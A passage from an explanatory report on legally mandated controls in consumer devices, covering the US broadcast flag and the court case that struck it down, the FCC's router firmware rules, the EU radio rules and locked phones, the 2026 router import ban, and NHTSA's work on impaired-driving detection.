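- from a computer to a monitor over an unprotected digital connection, but with no more than 350,000 pixels in each frame, about a sixth of the number in a full high-definition picture.

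A receiver that had not checked for the flag had to apply much the same limits, so a manufacturer could not avoid them by leaving out the check. Viewers could record as many programmes as they liked, but each digital recording had to be playable only on the machine that made it or use an approved recording method. The rules did not let broadcasters use the flag to forbid copying altogether, although Welborn (2005) suggested in *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, a report written for Congress, that a broadcaster might do so. Stations could use the basic marker, but not the additional bits that the technical standard reserved for further instructions.

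The FCC also had to decide how hard the protection should be to defeat. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which represents the Hollywood studios, wanted devices that could resist experts. The FCC required only that an ordinary user not be able to defeat the protection with generally available tools, which it defined to include screwdrivers, soldering irons and software for taking programs apart.

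The studios and five electronics companies also proposed ways for a technology to be approved, one of which was the approval of three major studios or broadcasting groups, at least two of them studios. TV Technology's *FCC Approves Broadcast Flag* reports that the five companies' own technology would have stopped all transmission of flagged programmes over the internet, and that Philips and others objected that the plan would shut out less restrictive competitors. The FCC did not want one industry to control the list, so it let any company submit a technology, gave opponents 20 days to object and made the decision itself. In 2004 it approved 13 systems, according to the trade publication TWICE (2004). Manufacturers therefore had a specification and a choice of parts well before the deadline.

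### The arguments over the rule

The studios argued that viewers could copy digital programmes endlessly without loss of quality, and that a programme available free online would be worth less when its owners sold repeats, foreign rights or discs. They said they would keep their best material for cable and satellite services, which could encrypt it. Viacom, which then owned CBS, threatened to stop the network's high-definition broadcasts unless the FCC acted, according to Next TV's *Court Won’t Salute FCC’s Broadcast Flag*. The threat was serious for the FCC, which had to move the country to digital television and feared that viewers would not buy digital sets if there was little to watch. Congress had set the end of 2006 as the target date for ending analogue broadcasts.

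Opponents said the danger was remote. By one estimate, uploading an hour of high-definition television could take up to four days on an ordinary broadband connection, and EFF said that the television programmes already circulating online came from analogue broadcasts and cable. The FCC conceded that mass copying of high-definition programmes was not imminent. But it wanted to act before people had bought millions of unrestricted receivers, because a rule for new ones would then achieve little.

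Critics also doubted that the flag would work, because anyone could make a good copy from an analogue output or an older receiver. The FCC replied that a "speed bump" for most users was enough, and pointed to DVDs, which brought in a record $11.6 billion in 2002 even though people had broken their copy protection. The DVD figures show that an industry can prosper after its copy protection is broken, but not how much the protection contributed. A partial barrier is also less useful here than it is for banknotes, because a counterfeiter who defeats the detector produces notes for himself, whereas one person with an old receiver could upload a programme to the internet for everyone.

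Encrypting the broadcasts would have been more secure, but the FCC rejected that option because it would have made existing digital receivers useless without new equipment. It chose the broadcast flag instead, a weaker control that did not affect people who already owned receivers.

Libraries and consumer groups objected that the flag would interfere with lawful uses. Copyright law lets teachers and libraries make some copies without permission, but a receiver cannot determine why a copy is being made. Welborn gave the example of a student who could not email herself a project containing a clip, because no approved technology worked with email. The American Foundation for the Blind feared that the flag would interfere with devices that convert programmes into accessible formats. The FCC declined to exempt news, partly because broadcasters said their news had commercial value and partly because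 it did not want to sort programmes by type. In a partial dissent quoted in Next TV's *FCC Adopts Broadcast-Flag Rules*, Commissioner Michael Copps objected that stations could lock up "even broadcasts of government meetings".

Open-source software raised the same problem as GIMP did for banknote detection, because by then a program on an ordinary computer could act as a demodulator. A program that its users may alter probably could not meet the FCC's standard of resistance to ordinary tools. EFF asked the FCC to exempt software demodulators, but the FCC refused for the time being and invited further comments on the problem.

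### The library associations' lawsuit

Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the rule. They argued that the FCC had no authority to make it, that it conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had not reasoned properly. *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005) addresses only whether the groups could sue and whether the FCC had the authority to make the rule.

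A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. After the hearing in February 2005, the judges were not satisfied that the groups had standing and asked for more evidence. The groups submitted 13 sworn statements, including one from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University. Her library was helping a professor put short clips from a Univision talk show on a password-protected site for an online Spanish course. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful. The MPAA argued that any harm would come from manufacturers, who might eventually produce approved equipment that allowed such uses. The court called that argument specious because the rule would probably prevent the library from posting clips it could otherwise post. The case could proceed because the groups needed only one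 injured member.

This part of the ruling helps explain why the flag came before a court when printer dots did not. The flag's opponents could point to a published order and a named course that it would disrupt. The printer companies had an understanding with governments, so there was no order for a court to review, and someone whose pages carried dots would have struggled to prove an injury.

On the main question, the FCC admitted that no statute specifically allowed it to require the flag. It relied on ancillary jurisdiction, a power that courts have inferred from the general terms of the Communications Act of 1934. The FCC may use this power if two conditions hold:

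1. The subject of the rule falls within the FCC's general jurisdiction, which is interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio.
2. The rule is reasonably ancillary to a duty that Congress has given the FCC.

The Supreme Court had accepted in 1968 that the FCC could regulate cable television this way before any statute mentioned cable, because cable was plainly communication by wire and affected broadcasting. In 1979 it rejected rules that made cable operators open channels to outsiders, because the act forbade imposing similar duties on broadcasters. Those cases were mostly about the second condition, while the dispute over the flag was about the first.

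The act's definition of radio communication includes apparatus for receiving signals, so the FCC argued that it could regulate television sets at any time. The judges answered that the definition covers only apparatus "incidental to" a transmission. Programmes could be sent and received without the flag, which took effect only after reception, when the set was no longer communicating by radio as the act defines it. The rule therefore failed the first condition, however useful it was for the move to digital television.

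The court's line is less clear in engineering terms, because a receiver would have applied the flag to each moment of a programme while the station was still sending the next. The legal point still holds, since the rule concerned what happened to a signal once it had arrived. The judges also worried that if the power to regulate a receiver extended to everything the receiver did, the first condition would limit almost nothing. They cited a 1972 case in which another appeals court held that the FCC could not stop the construction of the Sears Tower in Chicago. The building would cause ghost images on nearby television screens, but that did not make its construction a form of communication.

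At the time, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously refused to do so here because that practice applied only where Congress had delegated authority to the agency. The FCC had reason to expect this result, since its order admitted that it had never before used ancillary jurisdiction over equipment makers in this way. Commissioner Abernathy had voted for the rule despite doubting the FCC's authority, and had hoped for a court ruling before the rule took effect.

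### Controls that Congress wrote into law

Two earlier acts of Congress supported the court's reading, since neither would have been necessary if the FCC had always had general authority over receivers. In 1962 most American television sets could not pick up the UHF channels, and the All-Channel Receiver Act let the FCC require sets that could "adequately" receive every television frequency. An early version of the bill would have let the FCC set minimum performance standards for all televisions, but Congress removed that provision. In 1980 the same appeals court stopped the FCC from forcing improvements in UHF reception beyond existing technology. In 1982 Congress also let the FCC require home electronics to resist radio interference.

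The 1962 act gave viewers more channels and blocked nothing, so it did not impose a built-in control. But it makes a useful comparison, because the FCC relied on it in 2002 to require digital tuners in new television sets, and the appeals court upheld that order in 2003. A digital tuner cost far more to add than the flag, which Zenith expected to cost very little in sets that already had digital outputs. Yet the same court rejected the flag within two years of upholding the tuner order, because a statute authorized only the tuner requirement.

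Congress had also mandated copy controls directly, in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The act required digital recorders that could make perfect copies of compact discs to include the Serial Copy Management System. A recorder with this system reads a marker in the digital signal. It will copy an original disc any number of times, but it marks each copy, and compliant recorders will not copy those copies. In return for this control and a royalty on sales, the act protected manufacturers from copyright suits over the recorders and consumers from suits over private, non-commercial copying.

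The act covered only machines designed or marketed mainly for making private audio recordings, so it left out general-purpose computers. Within a few years people were copying music on computers, and the dedicated recorders never became common in American homes. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act also did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, partly because the player took its files from a computer. The mandate was legally secure and caused little public argument, but it did almost nothing to limit the copying that record companies came to fear.

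In 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act required analogue video recorders to respond to a copy-protection system made by Macrovision. The system adds pulses to a part of the signal that a television does not display. The recorder's automatic gain control, which adjusts for signals that are too strong or too weak, reacts to the pulses and spoils the copy. Congress let copyright owners use the system on rented tapes and pay-per-view films but not on ordinary broadcasts. The requirement still applied in 2016, when Funai, the last known maker of video recorders, stopped production and hardly anybody was still taping films.

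The 1998 act also provides that nothing in its section on copy protection requires consumer electronics or computers to respond to any particular protection measure. Opponents of the flag read this as a ban on such mandates. The FCC replied that the provision limited only that section, not other rules. The court did not need to decide who was right.

In 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to require copy protection in all "digital media devices", which covered almost any hardware or software able to reproduce copyrighted works in digital form. If manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups had not agreed on standards within a year, the FCC would have written them. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group that opposed the bill, later described it as putting a "copyright cop" in consumer electronics and PCs. Disney supported the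 bill, Intel and much of the computer industry opposed it, and it never left committee.

The 1992 and 1998 laws each covered one kind of recorder, on terms the affected industries had negotiated. The Hollings bill would have made companies that sold neither films nor music pay to build protection for them into machines that people bought mostly for other purposes. This pattern fits the political view, but the supplier view can also explain it, because far fewer companies made video recorders than made hardware and software in general.

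### The return to Congress and the encoding rules

After the ruling, the studios went back to Congress, as Schultz (2005) had expected in *Broadcast Flag Regulations Overturned*. Their ally Ted Stevens, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the subject required an act of Congress, according to TV Technology's *Stevens seeks to hoist broadcast flag*. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* describes a 2006 proposal, included in two larger telecommunications bills, to give the FCC express authority for the flag.

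Some other proposals would have authorised a similar flag for digital radio, and a House bill covered analogue as well as digital television, according to an article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. At a Senate hearing reported in TV Technology's *Senate Takes Up the Broadcast Flag*, Leslie Harris of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that requests for other technology mandates would follow the flag. These proposals gave her warning some support, since the flag's supporters were already asking for more.

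None of these bills became law. Their failure is weaker evidence that politics was against the flag than the court's ruling is, because the main telecommunications bill stalled largely over network neutrality, or whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike. A separate flag bill might have done better, though libraries and part of the computer industry would still have opposed it. The flag's supporters also found it harder over time to argue that it was urgent. CBS did not stop broadcasting in high definition, and the country's full-power stations ended analogue transmission in June 2009 without a flag. The FCC (2011) deleted the rules from its regulations as obsolete.

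The limit on the FCC's authority also affected rules that protected viewers. In 2003, alongside the flag, the FCC adopted encoding rules that limited cable and satellite companies' use of copy controls on their programmes. The rules followed an agreement between the cable and electronics industries, and satellite companies said they had been excluded from it. Courthouse News' *FCC Encoding Rules Sent Back to Drawing Board* reports that Dish Network challenged the rules because it said they prevented deals with studios to show new films. In January 2013 the same appeals court held that the FCC could not impose the rules on satellite companies, and it vacated the whole order because its parts could not be separated. Judge Harry Edwards, who had written the flag opinion, agreed with the result but thought the FCC might have such power in other circumstances if it showed a proper connection to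 its statutory duties.

Neither ruling affected the FCC's express power to certify equipment that transmits radio signals, which covers wireless routers.

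## FCC radio rules and locked router firmware

No company may import or market a Wi-Fi router in the United States until the FCC, or a body it designates, has certified the model. In 2014 the FCC used this requirement to stop people from changing the radio settings of Wi-Fi equipment. Within about two years some manufacturers had locked all the software in their routers, although the commissioners had never voted to require this.

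### Interference with airport radar

Airports use Terminal Doppler Weather Radar to detect dangerous winds near their runways. The radar operates between 5.6 and 5.65 GHz, inside a range that the FCC opened to Wi-Fi in 2003 on the condition that equipment there used dynamic frequency selection (DFS). A router with DFS checks for radar before it starts transmitting and keeps checking afterwards. If it detects radar, it changes channels or stops transmitting.

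In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration reported that unlicensed equipment was interfering with its radars. According to the FCC's *First Report and Order* (2014), most of the equipment responsible was approved only for higher frequencies, where the rules did not require dynamic frequency selection (DFS). Manufacturers built most 5 GHz equipment to work from the 4 GHz bands to almost 6 GHz and relied on software to keep each device within its permitted range. Users or outside companies had changed that software and then run the equipment at high power from elevated sites. Investigators also found some models that let users switch DFS off. They traced no interference to certified equipment working as approved.

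The rule covered many more people than had caused the trouble. The order lists enforcement actions against eleven companies, including AT&T, but none against householders. A 2012 FCC warning had focused on wireless internet providers with fixed outdoor installations. But home routers had the same kind of adjustable radio, and the commissioners reasoned that anyone could reprogram any 5 GHz device to operate outside its approved frequencies.

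### The 2014 rule and the question about DD-WRT

The order, which the FCC adopted on 31 March 2014, required manufacturers to "take steps to prevent unauthorized software changes" to all equipment in these bands, in order to keep radios within their approved limits. In the introduction, however, the commissioners described the duty more broadly, as securing all of a device's software "to prevent its modification".

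The FCC rejected two other controls. The first would have made modified equipment stop working, either altogether, as broadcasters wanted, or only in the radar bands, as Cisco wanted. Ericsson and Motorola Solutions objected to the complexity and cost, and the FCC agreed. The second would have made each device transmit an identifier, which the FCC's field staff had found would help them locate sources of interference. An identifier would have left owners free to change their software, but an owner who replaced the software might also have removed the identifier.

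The FCC let each manufacturer choose its own method of protection, much as CALEA lets carriers choose how to build wiretaps. Industry had asked for this freedom, and the cable companies' association warned that specific technical requirements would raise the cost of equipment. An engineering standards committee proposed limiting the duty to devices that control a network. The FCC applied it to all devices, including those that only join a network, because someone might reprogram a laptop to act as an access point.

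Manufacturers had to describe their method when they applied for certification. The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2015) warns that equipment approved under the old rules could not stay on the market after 2 June 2016, and that penalties ran from $16,000 to $160,000 for each violation or each day of a continuing one. Routers already installed could remain in use.

The commissioners left it to the FCC's engineering office to explain which protections would be good enough. In March 2015 the office issued *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, a list of questions for applicants (U-NII is the FCC's name for unlicensed 5 GHz equipment). One question was how the manufacturer prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". Firmware is the software stored in a device that makes it run, and DD-WRT is a free replacement for a router's original firmware. People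 install replacement firmware to add functions or to get security fixes that the manufacturer no longer supplies.

The question did not forbid DD-WRT, but an applicant who replied that nothing prevented users from installing it could expect further questions. The engineers also gave unauthenticated firmware as an example of weak security. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that locking the firmware completely was the safest answer.

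### Why manufacturers locked everything

Locking all of a router's firmware is simple. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the router rejects any version without a valid signature. Locking only the radio is harder, because many routers put the processor and radio on one chip and keep the radio's software in the same file as everything else. The manufacturer has to move the limits on frequency and power somewhere that replacement firmware cannot reach, such as separate memory or memory that the factory can write only once. iFixit, a repair company, judged locking all the firmware much easier than protecting the radio alone.

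High Tech Forum's *FCC Clarifies the Ask for Wi-Fi Routers* goes further and argues that, because of how Wi-Fi chips were designed, separating the radio controls from the rest of the firmware would have required new hardware. Linksys is some evidence against this. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linksys Says Yes to Open Source Firmware* reports that the company worked with the chip maker Marvell and the developers of OpenWrt, another free router system, to keep the radio data apart from the firmware. But Linksys did this only for its WRT routers, which hobbyists favoured, and blocked custom firmware on the rest. The work was evidently profitable only where enough customers wanted to install their own firmware. Whether a narrow control was possible also depended on the chip supplier, as the supplier view would predict.

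The certification process did not correct this imbalance. Examiners could reject a lock for being too weak, but no rule let them reject one for being too broad. Unnecessary locks stopped owners from installing harmless software, but probably too few owners wanted to do so to affect sales.

### The campaign and the FCC's clarification

The dispute became public in 2015, when the FCC proposed extending the software duty to more kinds of radio equipment. The Register's *America's crackdown on open-source Wi-Fi router firmware* (2015) quotes a proposal to bar outside parties from modifying devices unless they obtained their own certification. A volunteer project that gives its software away could hardly obtain certification for every router it supports.

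Open-source developers and digital-rights groups formed the Save WiFi coalition, and more than 1,000 people sent comments through an EFF website. The campaign's best argument was that the radar rule would leave more insecure equipment on the internet. CERT/CC, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had found in 2014–15 that home routers often contained old software with known flaws and went without updates for long periods. If manufacturers neglected their routers and also locked them, owners could not fix the flaws themselves. Some campaigners wanted even the part of the firmware that controls the radio to stay open, which the FCC could not allow while enforcing its limits.

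Julius Knapp, the head of the engineering office, replied in a post on 12 November 2015, which *FCC update re: modifications of device software* (Ronan, 2015) reproduces. He wrote that the FCC had not meant to order the wholesale blocking of open-source firmware, and that the question about DD-WRT had caused confusion. His office issued revised guidance the same day. A later certification filing, Amped Wireless' *Software Security Requirements For U-NII Devices*, reflects the change. Its first question covers only updates to elements that can affect the radio's settings.

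Manufacturers still had a reason to lock the whole device after the FCC removed the misleading question. Another manufacturer answered the revised questions in a filing with the same title as the guidance, *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, stating that the Wi-Fi software was embedded in the system firmware, in memory that third parties could not access. The manufacturer could therefore still meet the FCC's requirement under the narrower wording by closing the whole device. One filing cannot show how common this was.

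### TP-Link and the 2016 settlement

TP-Link, a Chinese manufacturer, became the best-known case. It told customers that it was limiting its American routers because new FCC regulations required manufacturers to prevent "certain firmware customizations". In practice, the company blocked all outside firmware. Techdirt's *Despite New FCC Rules, Linksys, Asus Say They'll Still Support Third Party* points out that the rules did not require this, and accuses TP-Link of taking the cheapest route and blaming the regulator. TP-Link had a better excuse than this suggests, because it had been preparing its lock while the FCC's guidance still named DD-WRT.

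In August 2016 the FCC announced a settlement under which TP-Link paid $200,000. According to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*, the company had sold routers with a user setting that let them exceed their approved power on certain restricted channels. The offence was offering this setting, which let users choose a country, rather than locking the firmware. CommLawBlog (2016), written by communications lawyers, explains that manufacturers sell the same hardware worldwide and use a country code to adjust it to local rules. It places the violation in the 5 GHz band, while EFF and Techdirt place it at 2.4 GHz, which the 2014 rule did not cover.

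The FCC used the settlement to push TP-Link toward allowing third-party firmware. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* quotes the terms, under which TP-Link would "investigate security solutions" that would permit outside firmware on certain 5 GHz routers while protecting the radio settings. EFF at first reported that the company would have to allow such firmware, but TP-Link had promised only to investigate. In a statement that August, quoted by EFF, TP-Link (2016) said outside developers must demonstrate that their designs give no access to frequency or power levels, which put the burden of proof on volunteers.

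CommLawBlog also pointed out that no FCC rule required routers to accept outside software, and its lawyers could not recall another settlement based on a general policy rather than a specific rule. The FCC could therefore bargain with a company that had broken some other rule, but it had no similar leverage over a manufacturer that had only blocked outside software. Asus promised, without a settlement, to keep supporting outside firmware.

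TP-Link's lock and the company's explanation for it are well documented, but it is much less clear how many other manufacturers locked their routers because of the FCC. Linux Pro Magazine reported that most vendors chose to ban open-source firmware, but gave no count. Manufacturers also have their own reasons to lock firmware. TP-Link's *Our Security Commitment* now presents signed and encrypted firmware as a defence against attackers inserting malicious code, and does not use radio rules to justify it. The FCC's rule may have led some companies to lock their firmware sooner, when they would have done so eventually anyway.

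### The European radio rules and locked phones

A similar argument began in Europe in 2025. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2021 under its Radio Equipment Directive has applied since 1 August 2025, according to *Radio Equipment Directive Cybersecurity Testing* (2025), a guide from the British standards and testing company BSI. It requires radio equipment within its scope to avoid harming networks, protect users' personal data and support features that protect against fraud. The Bluetooth SIG's *Advisory regarding the EU's new Radio Equipment Directive* describes the accompanying technical standards as mostly about risk assessment, testing and documentation.

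Days before the deadline, Samsung removed the option to unlock the bootloader from phones with its One UI 8 software. The bootloader is the program that starts a phone and decides which operating system it may load, so owners could no longer install alternative versions of Android. SamMobile (2025), a Samsung news site, relayed a report that the European rules were the likely cause because they required manufacturers to block unauthorised software.

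None of the three requirements explicitly obliges a phone to reject software its owner chooses, but a locked bootloader is one way to meet them, since altered software might leak data or misuse a network. Article 3(3)(i) of the directive would let the Commission require that equipment load only software whose compliance has been demonstrated, but the 2021 regulation did not bring that clause into force. Samsung's removal of the option is documented, while the link to the law is inferred from the timing. That inference is weaker because Samsung had already denied the option to American owners, whom the European rules did not cover, and then removed it in every other country, not just in Europe. The company may have preferred locked phones and used the deadline as a convenient time to finish the change.

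### The 2026 ban on foreign-made routers

On 23 March 2026 the FCC added all consumer routers produced abroad to its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive FCC certification, so companies cannot lawfully bring new models to market. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers To Covered List* explains that production covers any major stage, including design and development, and that the government justified the action partly by citing the role of foreign routers in attacks such as Salt Typhoon.

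The FCC's ban on new foreign-made consumer routers adds no function to any router, so it is not a built-in control. But it shows how much a state can do through certification without persuading buyers. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Bans Import of New Foreign-Made Wi-Fi Routers* (2026) reports that the ban affected every major manufacturer, including the American company Netgear. *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (Hively, July 2026) found no wholly domestic alternative. Companies can apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for exemptions of up to 18 months, and National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer Routers to Banned Equipment List* (2026) notes that applicants must supply a plan to move production to the United States. Congress and the FCC built the certification system to control radio interference, and it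 now also serves industrial policy.

The ban also affects software updates, because manufacturers generally cannot change a listed model that already has approval. Since March 2026 their security patches for these models have depended on an FCC waiver, which lasts until 1 March 2027 and covers updates that repair flaws and keep routers working. In 2014 the FCC had already limited the software that other people could put on a router. If the waiver ended without a replacement, owners of locked routers might have no lawful source of patches from the manufacturer and no way to install anyone else's.

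The FCC has continued to widen its Covered List while granting exceptions. Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* describes a July plan to cover the parts inside finished products, and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes a shift from naming particular companies to barring whole categories of goods. In October, the FCC gave members of two cable industry associations a year's permission to use modified versions of foreign routers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*. Refusing certification can keep a product off the market at once, but the repeated waivers suggest that it cannot bring the government's preferred routers to market as quickly.

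## Impaired-driving detection in new cars

A control that stops a car from starting is more obvious than the restrictions on changing router software, which few people noticed. In 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars, began to require a device that stopped a car from starting unless the people in front fastened their seat belts. Congress abolished the requirement 14 months later. A 2021 law orders NHTSA to write a standard for cars that detect impaired drivers and stop or restrict them. By late October 2026 the agency had not proposed one.

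### The seat-belt interlock

Drivers had learned to silence earlier seat-belt reminders by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it so it could not retract. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), a study of seat-belt technology, describes the interlock as an attempt to defeat both tricks. From 15 August 1973, a new car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or more than four inches out of their stowed position. An alarm sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

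Jerry Mashaw, a Yale legal scholar who co-wrote a history of car safety regulation, says that Congress received more letters complaining about the seat-belt interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate special prosecutor, known as the "Saturday Night Massacre". *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a White House memorandum advising President Ford on the bill, lists the interlock ban first among its provisions. The bill became law on 27 October 1974, and NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement two days later. Under the ban, as recorded in the U.S. Code (2009), no standard could require or allow a seat-belt interlock, and a warning buzzer could sound only during the eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

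On the supplier view, the interlock should have succeeded, because it was inexpensive, a limited number of carmakers installed it, and nobody could buy a new car without it. Congress intervened because the device annoyed voters, not because NHTSA lacked authority. It kept the short buzzer, which had the same purpose but did not stop anyone from driving. The episode is the clearest evidence in the record that a visible burden can end a control that meets every other condition.

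The episode also influenced the law on later standards. A car safety standard must be "practicable", and in 1979 the D.C. Circuit held that NHTSA must consider popular reaction when judging this. The court doubted that a system could be practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that began work on the new standard, cites this ruling and adds that federal law lets owners disable safety equipment in their own cars, although dealers and repair shops may not do it for them.

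### What section 24220 requires

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act became law on 15 November 2021. Supporters call it the HALT Act, after the Abbas family of Michigan, whom a drunk driver killed in 2019. It applies to new vehicles that carry 12 or fewer people, except motorcycles and trucks built mainly for goods. NHTSA can require either of two kinds of detection, or a combination:

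- a system that monitors how a person is driving and accurately identifies whether the driver may be impaired;
- a system that detects whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration is at or above 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in every state except Utah, where it is 0.05.

Both must work "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. This rules out the breath-test locks that courts order for convicted drivers, because the driver has to blow into them. A sensor in the start button could qualify, since the driver has to press the button anyway.

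Both must also be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". Before a trip, the system could block the ignition or keep the car in park. For a moving car, NHTSA lists slowing it to a low speed, stopping it in its lane or steering it to the shoulder. Steering to the shoulder requires equipment that can change lanes, and stopping in the lane may cause the kind of crash the law is meant to prevent. A lockout before the trip could strand someone late at night or in the path of a wildfire, so NHTSA asked whether cars should have an emergency override and how to stop drunk drivers from using it routinely.

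The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule. The Secretary of Transportation may extend this by up to three years if a standard cannot yet meet car safety law's general requirements to be practicable, be stated in objective terms and meet a safety need. Until it issues a rule, NHTSA must report to Congress every year, and after ten years it must explain what is preventing one. The law's text on timing sets no penalty for delay. Section 24220 provides the statutory support that the broadcast flag rule lacked, but NHTSA has not yet issued a rule under it.

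### What the sensors can measure

Since 2008 NHTSA has worked on alcohol sensors with the non-profit Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety. Their breath sensor draws in air and measures how much infrared light its alcohol and carbon dioxide absorb. The carbon dioxide reading shows how far the breath has mixed with other air, which helps the system estimate the alcohol level and tell the driver's breath from a passenger's. The version available for fleet vehicles when NHTSA issued its 2024 notice was not passive, because the driver still had to aim a puff of breath at the sensor.

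The touch sensor shines near-infrared light into the skin of the driver's hand. The reflected light varies with the chemistry of the skin, including the alcohol in its small blood vessels. Gloves might interfere with the reading, and a sober passenger could press the button. Mouthwash, hand sanitiser or a drink spilled on someone's clothes can cause errors in breath sensors.

Cameras track the driver's eyes, eyelids and head but do not measure alcohol. Software can combine the camera data with steering and lane position to infer that something is wrong, but identifying the cause is harder. In University of Iowa research for NHTSA, software trained to recognise drunk drivers occasionally classified drowsy ones as drunk. Sunglasses can hide the driver's eyes, and lane-keeping assistance can mask weaving.

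An alcohol sensor can enforce a clear legal limit, but the same alcohol concentration affects people differently, and some regular drinkers show less decline in skill. A camera system comes closer to measuring whether someone can drive safely, but it is more likely to misidentify the cause of what it detects. In a December 2024 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA reviewed 331 detection technologies and found none on sale that could identify alcohol impairment during driving.

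### The February 2026 report

NHTSA's next report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives no date for a rule. According to the report, crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the 0.08 limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all US traffic deaths. NHTSA expects mature technology to have a "dramatic impact" on safety, but its reasons for not proposing a standard have barely changed since 2024. No production car can passively measure whether a driver is at the legal limit. The breath and touch sensors are not ready for consumer cars, although several states are testing a directed-breath version in their own vehicles.

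NHTSA also lacks a finished test. Carmakers must be able to know in advance whether a car will pass, so the test has to be more repeatable than one that uses intoxicated volunteers. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates an impaired person's breath, but it can't study how the rest of the vehicle affects the reading in production cars because none have alcohol sensors.

In the most quoted passage, NHTSA calls the present error rate around the legal limit "unacceptably high" and says that, with about 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, even 99.9% accuracy "could result in millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually. This figure includes both stopping or restricting drivers who should be free to drive and failing to stop impaired ones, so it is not a forecast of how many sober people the system would strand.

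The figure is also lower than a simple calculation would give, since errors on 0.1% of 227 billion trips would total 227 million. Missed drunk drivers do not explain the difference, because the report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, and missing 0.1% of those would add only 127,000 errors. The agency may have had in mind a period when few cars had the system. If one trip in twenty were in such a car, the total would be about 11 million. It may instead have assumed that most errors would involve people who had been drinking and were close to the limit. NHTSA shows no calculation, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

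### How often a stopped driver would be sober

Impaired-driving detection has the same problem as gun detection in 3D printers, because the offence is rare. About one trip in 1,800 is impaired, based on two figures that NHTSA cites. The table assumes that every car has the system, and that it tests each trip once and catches nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips.

| Sober trips wrongly stopped | Wrong stops a year | Share of all stops that are wrong |
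|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 million | 0.2% |

At 99.9% accuracy, nearly two-thirds of the drivers the system stopped would be fit to drive. Someone who drives three times a day would be wrongly refused about once a year. NHTSA's "millions to tens of millions" corresponds to the second and third rows, where the system is 10 to 100 times more accurate than in the agency's own example.

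The table treats errors as random, but they would probably cluster. A person just under the limit is more likely to get a wrong reading than one who has drunk nothing, and a nurse who uses hand sanitiser all day might get wrong readings repeatedly. A second test would remove most random errors, but it would not help if the cause were still present. Cameras that check throughout a journey have many more chances to make a mistake than a sensor that checks once.

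The system could be worth having even with a high number of wrong stops. NHTSA puts the social cost of the deaths at about $165 billion a year. If the system prevented all of them, 227 million wrong stops would have to cost drivers more than $700 each to cancel the benefit. This comparison overstates the benefit by ignoring the price of the equipment and assuming that nobody disables it, but understates it by leaving out injuries. A lockout could therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still fail politically, because most drivers would know someone who had been wrongly locked out, while nobody could identify the people it had saved.

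NHTSA has considered starting with a blood alcohol limit of 0.15, at which sensors might be more accurate. Drivers at or above that level are involved in nearly two-thirds of alcohol-impaired driving deaths, so the rule would keep much of the benefit without affecting drivers near the legal limit. But the agency described this as a first phase, because the law's alcohol option refers to 0.08.

### The "kill switch" dispute

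Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigns on behalf of victims and bereaved families, argues in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology "already exists today" and would provide a normal driving experience to everyone except those attempting to drive drunk. Prototypes do exist, but the claim conflicts with NHTSA's findings if it means equipment ready for new cars. Giving all other drivers a normal experience would require a lower error rate than anyone has yet achieved.

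Supporters in Congress see the delay as a failure to carry out the law. In September 2025, Dingell and Lujan pressed NHTSA's new head to implement the law fully (*Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*). Other advocates accept that the technology needs time. According to Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024), one group wanted NHTSA to phase it in, partly so that the agency could correct misinformation.

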